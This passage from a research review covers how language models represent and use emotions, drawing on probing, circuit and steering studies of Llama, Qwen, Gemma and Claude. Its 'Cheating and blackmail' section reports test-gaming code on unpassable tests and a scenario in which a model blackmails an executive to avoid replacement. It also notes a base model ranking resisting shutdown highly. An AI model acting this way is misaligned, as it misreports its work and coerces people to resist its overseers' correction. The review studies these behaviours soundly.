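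*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found a similar separation in 200 replies. The user's emotion had the highest value of any emotion in 85 per cent of the activations taken from the replies when the user was grateful, 10 per cent when the user was furious and none when the user was devastated. This difference makes sense because a good reply can share a user's gratitude but shouldn't be furious when the user is. The model still attended to the user's feelings, giving each emotional word in the message 1.89 times as much attention as each other word.

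### Context, negation and people mentioned again

The prompts about a marriage and a dose of Tylenol suggested that Claude's early layers represent the emotional content of the words themselves, while later layers reflect the situation. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same pattern with negation when they compared users who said they felt an emotion with users who said they did not. At the emotion word, the vector for that emotion had similar values in both cases in the early layers. By the late layers, its value had dropped almost to zero in the negated version but was still high in the other.

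GPT-2 small also corrects for negation over successive layers. It therefore can't be representing only the sentiment of each word in isolation, but it could be representing the speaker's feeling, a character's feeling or the tone of the whole phrase.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a sharper test with 16 texts that give two people different emotions and then refer to both people again. For example, a text might describe Maya as calm and Tom as furious, and then mention "her" and "him". At "her", the value along the "calm" vector was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the value for the other person's emotion stayed low.

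This result is consistent with the model retrieving Ruth's grief at the end of the letter. The author's mood would not produce it, because the author is the same person throughout, and neither would the tone of the latest words, because "her" is neutral. Tigges and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, which represents Jack's feelings about parties again at the second mention of his name.

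However, Hollowell points out that a single direction for fear has no built-in link to a character, so a high value shows that fear is relevant at a token but not who is afraid. The link must lie elsewhere, perhaps in a combination of directions or in the connections that attention makes between tokens. He also notes that nobody has yet replicated these token-by-token findings in Gemma.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

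To look for separate representations of the user's and the assistant's emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They then built four sets of emotion vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and who was speaking:

| Whose emotion | While the human speaks | While the assistant speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Human's | present speaker | other speaker |
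| Assistant's | other speaker | present speaker |

The similar pairs of vectors lay on the diagonals of the table. The vector for an angry human, measured while the human spoke, closely matched the vector for an angry assistant, measured while the assistant spoke. The two "other speaker" vectors also matched each other, but were nearly at right angles to the "present speaker" vectors. If Claude had dedicated directions for the human's emotions and the assistant's, the vectors within each row should have been similar.

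With this arrangement, one activation can represent two people's feelings at once. For example, if happiness in the present speaker has the direction (1, 0) and sadness in the other speaker has the direction (0, 1), an activation of (3, 2) represents 3 units of happiness in the present speaker and 2 of sadness in the other. Either amount can change without affecting the other. When the speakers swap roles, the model has to use different directions to represent each person's feelings.

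The researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and found the same directions, so the scheme does not depend on the assistant's role. The vectors from the original stories were closer to the "present speaker" set, although those stories are in the third person. The "other speaker" vectors also seem to include how the present speaker would react. For instance, the vector for the other speaker's panic may partly represent the calm that the present speaker should show in response.

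In the letter, Ruth's grief should lie along the "present speaker" direction during her quotation and possibly along the "other speaker" direction afterwards. This prediction goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment used dialogues between two people rather than quotations inside a narrative. Two sets of directions would also not be enough to track each person's emotion in a conversation among several people.

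### The search for a lasting emotional state

All these representations change with the text. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that represents a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker is talking about something else. They generated dialogues with an introduction describing a character's emotional state, then varied how much of it the character expressed. A single probe, trained on all the conditions together, had to choose among 15 emotions:

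| What the character does | Accuracy on new dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

Even on neutral topics, the probe was almost six times as accurate as guessing, which would be right 6.7 per cent of the time. At first, this looks like good evidence for a lasting state.

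The researchers then applied the probe to a large collection of natural documents. The values were very low overall, and even the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have learned peculiarities of its training dialogues. These could come from how the dialogues were generated, since a model told that a character is angry may write slightly different sentences about the weather. Such peculiarities would also appear in the test dialogues but not in natural documents. The probe was also more accurate when characters discussed other people than when they expressed their own emotion, which is odd for a measure of what a character feels.

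Sofroniew and colleagues suggest two ways Claude could still have a lasting estimate of a character's emotion that a linear probe would miss. One is a nonlinear code. Suppose two units have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for an angry character, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for a calm one. The units then average (0, 0) for both emotions, and no weighted sum of them separates the two, but multiplying their values does.

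The other possibility is that Claude leaves the information at earlier tokens and retrieves it when needed. At each token, an attention head computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. It also computes a query at the later token, and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match that query. Information about Ruth's grief could therefore stay at "died in March" during the passage about dancing, and attention could retrieve it at the final mention of her name. In that case, a probe on the words about the band would not detect it.

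The recurrent network of 2017 could not look back at earlier tokens, so a lasting sentiment unit was more useful there than it would be in a transformer. But the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained also kept information in their current activations that they needed only for later predictions, so transformers may both carry information forward and look back for it.

Retrieval fits the results for repeated mentions of a person better than a nonlinear code does, because the emotion reappears at exactly the tokens that refer to that person. But retrieval could account for almost any failure to find a lasting state, so it needs its own test. Researchers could overwrite the keys and values at "died in March" and check whether the grief still reappears at "Ruth". A simpler possible explanation for the probe's failure is that Claude has no lasting estimate of a speaker's emotion and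 works it out again from the text each time.

Zhang and Zhong tested persistence differently, by training a probe to recover the user's original emotion from a model's activations up to 400 tokens into its reply. The probe became less accurate further into the reply, and the signal faded sooner for positive emotions than for negative ones. But a reply to a sad user often stays sympathetic for several sentences, so the probe may have detected the tone of the reply rather than a stored estimate of the user's feeling.

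### Estimating other traits of the writer

An author's age does not change between paragraphs, so a model might keep a steadier estimate of traits like this than of emotions. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for estimates of four such traits in a chat model from Meta with 13 billion weights. GPT-3.5 and the Meta model wrote conversations in which the user had a specified age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status.

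The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe. The first read the activations at the end of an added sentence, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", which invites the model to make the inference. The second read them at the end of the user's last message, with no such invitation. The researchers also used the second kind for steering, and had GPT-4 judge whether pairs of replies matched the two types of user they had set:

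| Trait | Accuracy with the added sentence | Accuracy without it | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 97% |

The accuracy without the added sentence matters most here, because it shows that the model had information about the user before anyone asked for it. The steering results, from 30 questions per trait, show that changing this information affects the replies. When Chen and colleagues steered the model towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

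Language models generated the users, which probably made them more stereotyped than real people. A probe that works on these simulated teenagers, for example, may do much worse on real ones. Still, of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that a language model represents the author as a person, since the user writes one side of the conversation.

### How well "a model of the author's emotional state" fits

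The phrase suits the 2017 model fairly well, because the speaker in a review is almost always its author. It is too narrow for Claude, where the same directions represent the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant. The phrase also suggests a more lasting state than anyone has found. Sofroniew and colleagues prefer the term "operative" emotion, meaning the one most relevant to the current text and to predicting what comes next. That description also covers the "terrified" value in the Tylenol prompt.

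Most of these tests used models already tuned as assistants. Tuning may have strengthened the distinction between speakers, but it probably did not create Claude's emotion representations from scratch. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion vectors to Claude's base model, the values just before the reply correlated with the final model's at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones.

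The hardest case is still an author who is not a voice in the text, such as a novelist. To test this case, researchers would need stories by writers who recorded their moods while writing, with narrators and characters whose moods differed from the writers'. If a probe could recover the writers' moods from a model's activations on new stories more accurately than they could be predicted from the words alone, those activations would contain information about the writers' own emotional states.

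## Interventions in larger models: emotion circuits and their effect on what models write and do

To learn whether a representation of Ruth's grief affects what a model writes about her, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the text changes, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this for anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*. They worked mainly on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about three billion weights, and looked for the neurons and attention heads that give a reply its emotional tone.

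### Finding the neurons and heads

GPT-4o-mini wrote 160 neutral scenarios, such as sending a weekly report to a manager, and gave each a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, all without emotion words. The researchers ran Llama on each of these 480 events six times, with instructions such as "Always reply in anger". They kept a second set of 480 events for testing.

The instructions worked almost every time, so the researchers had six runs on each event that differed mainly in the emotion of the reply. They recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply and averaged it for each emotion, much as researchers did to build Claude's emotion vectors. Unlike in that work, they first subtracted the average of the six runs on the same event to remove the event's content. After some rescaling, this gave a direction v(e) for each emotion at every layer.

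The next step was to find out which components write along it. An MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activity, so its contribution to an emotion is a product:

contribution = activity × (neuron's list · v(e))

Suppose a neuron's output weights have a value of 0.9 along the anger direction, but its activity is only 0.1. It contributes 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A neuron with a value of 0.3 and an activity of 2 contributes 0.6, so it ranks higher. There was no such shortcut for attention heads, so the researchers set each head's output to zero in turn and recorded how far the value along the emotion direction fell.

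They then tested the highest-ranked components on the new events. In the ablation test, they kept the emotion instruction and set the top neurons in every layer to zero. They measured an emotion score, which is the value along the emotion direction summed over the layers. Silencing two or four neurons per layer lowered the score sharply, and silencing up to 128 lowered it comparatively little further. Silencing a handful of heads had a similar effect. In the enhancement test, they removed the instruction and added to the top components the change in activity that it normally causes. The score rose steeply at first, then levelled off as they included more components.

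These tests partly depend on how the neurons were selected. The researchers chose the neurons for writing along the emotion direction, so silencing them is almost bound to lower the value along it. Randomly chosen neurons had little effect, but they are a weak comparison because few of them write along that direction. The score also comes from inside the model, so it does not show whether Llama could still write an angry reply without the chosen neurons.

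Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from Alibaba. Random neurons again had little effect, but the comparison for heads was much less clear. The table shows the change in the emotion score:

| Heads set to zero in each layer | Chosen heads, range over six emotions | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −62 to −153 | −129 |
| 4 | −241 to −355 | −210 |
| 8 | −434 to −562 | −323 |

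With one head per layer, randomly chosen heads did more damage than the selected heads for every emotion except surprise. The top neurons were also less dominant than in Llama. Silencing the top eight per layer had only 27 to 43 per cent of the effect of silencing the top 512.

### Joining the components into circuits

A component that changes the activations in one layer may have little influence on the final output. To estimate that influence, Wang and colleagues pushed the residual stream slightly along an emotion direction after a single attention or MLP step. They measured how far the final activation moved along a reference direction for the same emotion, then divided that distance by the size of the push. Llama has 28 layers, so it has 56 such steps.

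Each emotion's circuit could include up to 560 components, an average of ten per step. Every step had a minimum allocation, and the rest went to the steps with more influence. The circuit then included the highest-ranked neurons or heads from each step, up to that step's allocation.

The circuits for different emotions shared on average 5.6 per cent of their neurons and 45.4 per cent of their attention heads. The researchers conclude that emotions have their own neurons but share attention pathways. The overlap in heads is weak evidence for shared pathways, because Llama-3.2-3B has only 24 heads per layer, and two random selections of ten from one layer would have about four in common.

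For the final test, they removed the emotion instruction, activated a whole circuit and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the reply's tone matched the intended emotion. They compared this with prompting and with ordinary steering along the emotion direction:

| Method | Llama, correct tone | Qwen, correct tone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 98.96% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary steering | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Activating the circuit | 99.65% | 66.18% |

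(The Qwen figures for prompting and steering are averages of the six emotions' results, and the Qwen circuit ran at double strength.)

In Llama, activating the circuit failed on about 10 of 2,880 replies and prompting failed on about 30. This small difference matters less than the fact that the circuit worked without any instruction. The circuit's lead over ordinary steering came largely from one emotion, surprise, where steering succeeded 68 per cent of the time and the circuit succeeded every time.

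In Qwen, prompting worked far better than either intervention. Activating the anger circuit produced angry replies to 39 per cent of bad events but fewer than 8 per cent of good ones, even though the researchers describe these mechanisms as independent of context. They suggest that Qwen's safety training makes it harder to steer towards negative emotions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the disgust circuit worked every time.

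Wang and colleagues studied only English and six basic emotions, and they say they do not know whether the circuits would remain after further training.

### Expressing an emotion and inferring one

The study does not establish how much of a model is involved in processing emotion. The researchers fixed the size of each circuit in advance and required a minimum number of components at every step, which guaranteed that the circuit would span the whole network. They also didn't trace how information passes between the components. The circuit that Tigges and colleagues found in GPT-2 is smaller, but it shows where several heads get their information and where they send it.

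To predict what an emotional author writes next, a model has to infer the feeling from the text so far, then use it to adjust the probabilities of the next words. Wang and colleagues studied only the second step. They gave the emotion in the instruction, so the model didn't have to infer it, and they subtracted the average of the six runs, which removed anything the model had inferred from the event itself.

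The second step is still part of predicting text, because to continue a furious letter, a model has to produce the words of a furious person. But the study used models tuned to follow instructions, and a base model continuing a letter may not use the same components.

### Steering Claude along emotion vectors

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides more evidence that a model uses its representations of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the vectors they had built from stories. They give steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length, so 0.5 means adding a vector half as long as an ordinary activation.

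One prompt contained the question "How does he feel?" and the start of an answer, "He feels", without identifying "he". Each of the 12 vectors tested made its own emotion word more likely and tended to make the others less likely. The effect went beyond single words. With the "sad" vector, Claude described a man sitting on the floor of an empty room with his head bowed.

Steering also showed that Claude can use a representation of someone else's emotion. The researchers applied their "present speaker" and "other speaker" vectors when the user had written only "Hi, Claude." Steering towards fear in the present speaker made Claude plead for help. Steering towards fear in the other speaker made it tell the user that they were safe, and steering towards anger in the other speaker made it apologise. Both of these last replies suit a user who feels that emotion. However, the evidence consists of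 single examples, and some are barely coherent, such as a "sad" reply that includes "I wish I could felt like I was gone".

The researchers also looked for representations of hidden emotions. They generated dialogues in which a character's situation called for one emotion but the character displayed another, and built vectors for the hidden emotion. These vectors bore little resemblance to the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. The hidden-anger vector was active when people said things like "I am not angry" in situations where they might well have been.

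In one test of these vectors, a friend offers help to David, whose grandmother has just died. Without steering, David says he feels lost. Adding the vector for hidden sadness makes him say "I'm fine" and ask to be left alone, while subtracting the ordinary "sad" vector makes him excited. Claude therefore seems to distinguish concealed sadness from an absence of sadness. A model needs this distinction when a hidden feeling affects the text, as it might in a review by someone paid to praise a product they hate.

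### Preferences, and the problem of strong steering

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the effect on choices using 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They had Claude choose between every pair and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities with higher values along the "blissful" vector tended to have higher scores (r = 0.71), and those with higher values along the "hostile" vector tended to have lower scores (r = −0.74).

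There were large exceptions. The activity with the highest score, openly admitting uncertainty, had a "blissful" value of only 0.004. Work that Claude finds boring had a higher "blissful" value, 0.023, but one of the lower scores.

The researchers then steered Claude at strength 0.5 on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely matched the correlation between the vector and Claude's unsteered preferences (r = 0.85).

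For the two vectors the researchers examined this way, the correlations were similar at all depths, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. This is another case in which a probe can find information at layers where changing it has little effect.

The earlier objection that strong steering produces activations no real text would cause also applies to the preference test. The researchers steered Claude with "blissful" while having it describe what it is like to defraud elderly people. At strength 0.3, Claude called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, Claude no longer mentioned fraud and instead described brightening someone's day. Claude may have chosen the steered activities more often because it no longer represented them correctly. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model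 or degrade its perception of the input.

The study's own measurements give a sense of how strong 0.5 is. Across a set of prompts, the average values along the 171 vectors just before Claude's replies ranged from −0.044 to 0.050, again as fractions of the activation's length. Steering at 0.5 therefore adds about ten times the largest of these averages. (Values at individual tokens can be higher.)

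General damage to the network would not easily explain why "blissful" and "hostile" have opposite effects, or why the effects of 35 vectors follow the unsteered correlations so closely. The vectors clearly carry information relevant to choice. But the 212- and 303-point effects may be a poor guide to how much the vectors affect Claude's preferences in ordinary use, when their values are much smaller.

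### Cheating and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues used much weaker steering, at strengths of 0.1 or less, to study misconduct. One experiment gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude could say so or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. Raising the steering strength along the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 per cent. The same change along the "calm" vector reduced it from about 65 to about 10 per cent.

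In one of these tasks, Claude had to add up a list of 100,000 numbers about five times faster than Python's built-in function. Without steering, it cheated in 30 per cent of attempts. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100 per cent, and steering away from it lowered the rate to zero. In one steered attempt, Claude noticed that the test lists were evenly spaced, checked ten numbers and applied a formula that gives wrong answers for most other lists. Its reasoning contained no visible signs of desperation, so the vector's effect on cheating would be hard to explain if it only made emotional words more likely.

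For the blackmail experiment, the researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's emails. It learns from them that the company is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The rates at strength 0.05 were:

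| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

A strength of 0.05 is about equal to the highest average value before ordinary replies, so the objection about abnormal states applies less to these results. Across six versions of the scenario run without steering, those with higher "desperate" values in the prompt also tended to produce more blackmail.

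Valence alone can't account for the effect, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering towards "desperate" increased it, even though "sad" and "desperate" belong to the same one of Claude's ten emotion clusters. The behaviour therefore depends on something more specific than a family of unpleasant emotions. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and those transcripts contained few moral reservations.

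A low blackmail rate did not always mean good behaviour, either. Blackmail peaked at a steering strength of about 0.025 along the "angry" vector and then declined. At 0.1, Alex angrily told the whole company about the affair, so it no longer had a secret to use for blackmail.

The "desperate" vector may also represent more than desperation. It is averaged over stories, one of which is about a man who keeps approaching a woman although his lawyer has warned that he will face arrest. If desperate characters often break rules in these stories, the vector will partly represent rule-breaking under pressure, and steering with it could produce cheating directly, without involving anything like the emotion. It would be useful to compare its effects with those of a vector from stories about desperate people who behave honourably.

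This mixture helps with predicting text. Knowing that a character is desperate helps partly because desperate people act differently, and a representation that linked the feeling to the likely behavior would improve predictions of both.

### What text prediction had already put in place

These effects could have come from training Claude as an assistant, in which case they would be little evidence of what a model learns by predicting text. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore compared the final model with its base version, using the same emotion vectors for both. The two models' values just before the reply correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. A straight-line fit to the base model's values would account for about 69 and 45 per cent of the variation in the final model's values, respectively.

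Post-training changed the pattern in much the same way on both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90). Values rose most for "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable", and fell most for "spiteful", "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic". The overall shift was towards emotions with lower arousal and more negative valence, and it was larger in later layers.

The replies changed accordingly. When a user called the model the wisest AI they had ever met, the base version said it was flattered, while the final version said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The researchers suggest that post-training moves the model away from both flattery and hostility. The gloom may be a side effect of discouraging enthusiasm.

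The base model's preferences also depended on the emotion vectors. When the researchers repeated the steering experiment on it, the vectors' effects again matched their correlations with unsteered preferences (r = 0.87, compared with 0.85 in the final model). The two models had similar preferences except on unsafe and misaligned activities. For example, the base model ranked resisting shutdown above formatting data into tables, and the final model reversed that order. Post-training thus seems to have changed some preferences while leaving the link between emotion and preference largely intact.

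This is good evidence that the representations and some of their effects come from predicting text. But that text may have included a lot of writing about AI assistants. One of the base model's replies reads, "I'm an AI assistant created by Anthropic", so the model had already learned something about the role. We can't infer from the comparison what a model would learn from novels and letters alone. The comparison also covers preferences but not cheating or blackmail, so the origin of those effects is less certain.

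Post-training can strengthen or weaken a model's emotional behaviour. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested how readily models produce responses that resemble distress. They found this instability in Google's Gemma and Gemini models but not in other families. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were similarly prone to expressing distress, but post-training made Gemma express substantially more of it and Qwen and OLMo less.

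Results from the three base models suggest that the ability to write distressed text comes from ordinary training data, while post-training determines how often the assistant writes that way. Soligo and colleagues also trained Gemma on just 280 pairs of responses with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the better response in each pair. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent, with no loss of capability. They still think it would be much better to change the earlier training that causes the problem.

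Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions might leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. Claude's vectors for hidden emotions make this a realistic possibility. Measuring values along Gemma's emotion vectors before and after the 280-pair training would show whether the training changed the representations or only reduced the distress Gemma expressed.

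### Whether these representations function as emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", by which they mean patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people feeling an emotion and produced by representations of emotion concepts. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that this definition leaves out much of what emotions do. They say the core functions of emotions are to help people interpret a situation and to reorganise attention, decision-making and motivation in response. A frightened person, for example, notices threats sooner, decides faster and gets ready to run.

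Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude partly meets the first condition, because its representations respond flexibly to context. But they think a consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of the concept than like an emotional state. In people, they say, the same emotion produces varied patterns of brain activity. They cite a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent and specific link between each emotion and particular brain regions.

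This comparison is not decisive, because an emotion vector is an average over many stories, and an average can be stable even when individual cases vary a lot. Du and colleagues found this pattern for sentiment in smaller models. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary from a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about the brain's.

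The argument about reorganisation is stronger. Goldenberg and Gross point out that a language model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token. Emotion vectors change the output as any other information in the context would, without narrowing attention, speeding up decisions or lastingly changing how the model handles new information. The failed search for a lasting emotional state in Claude supports the last point.

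Evidence about attention and speed is mostly missing, though. The sequence of calculations is fixed, but the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens depend on the activations, so a "terrified" vector could in principle make Claude attend more to threats. A model can also write more or less reasoning before it acts, which is roughly equivalent to deciding slowly or quickly. Researchers could measure both while steering. Goldenberg and Gross also count changes in the probability of an action among the effects of emotion, and the blackmail experiment found such a change.

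The disagreement has little bearing on whether predicting text leads a model to represent feelings. Goldenberg and Gross agree that Claude "has learned to represent emotional concepts". A model can use such concepts to predict a grieving character's words without having anything that deserves to be called an emotion.

None of these experiments addresses whether a model *experiences* anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a system without conscious feeling had emotions if it performed both functions, so their case does not rest on the absence of experience. Claude's own reports are little help, because the same "happy" vector that changes its description of an imaginary man also changes what it says about itself. When the researchers steered with that vector and asked "How do you feel?", Claude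 answered that it felt "quite content at the moment".
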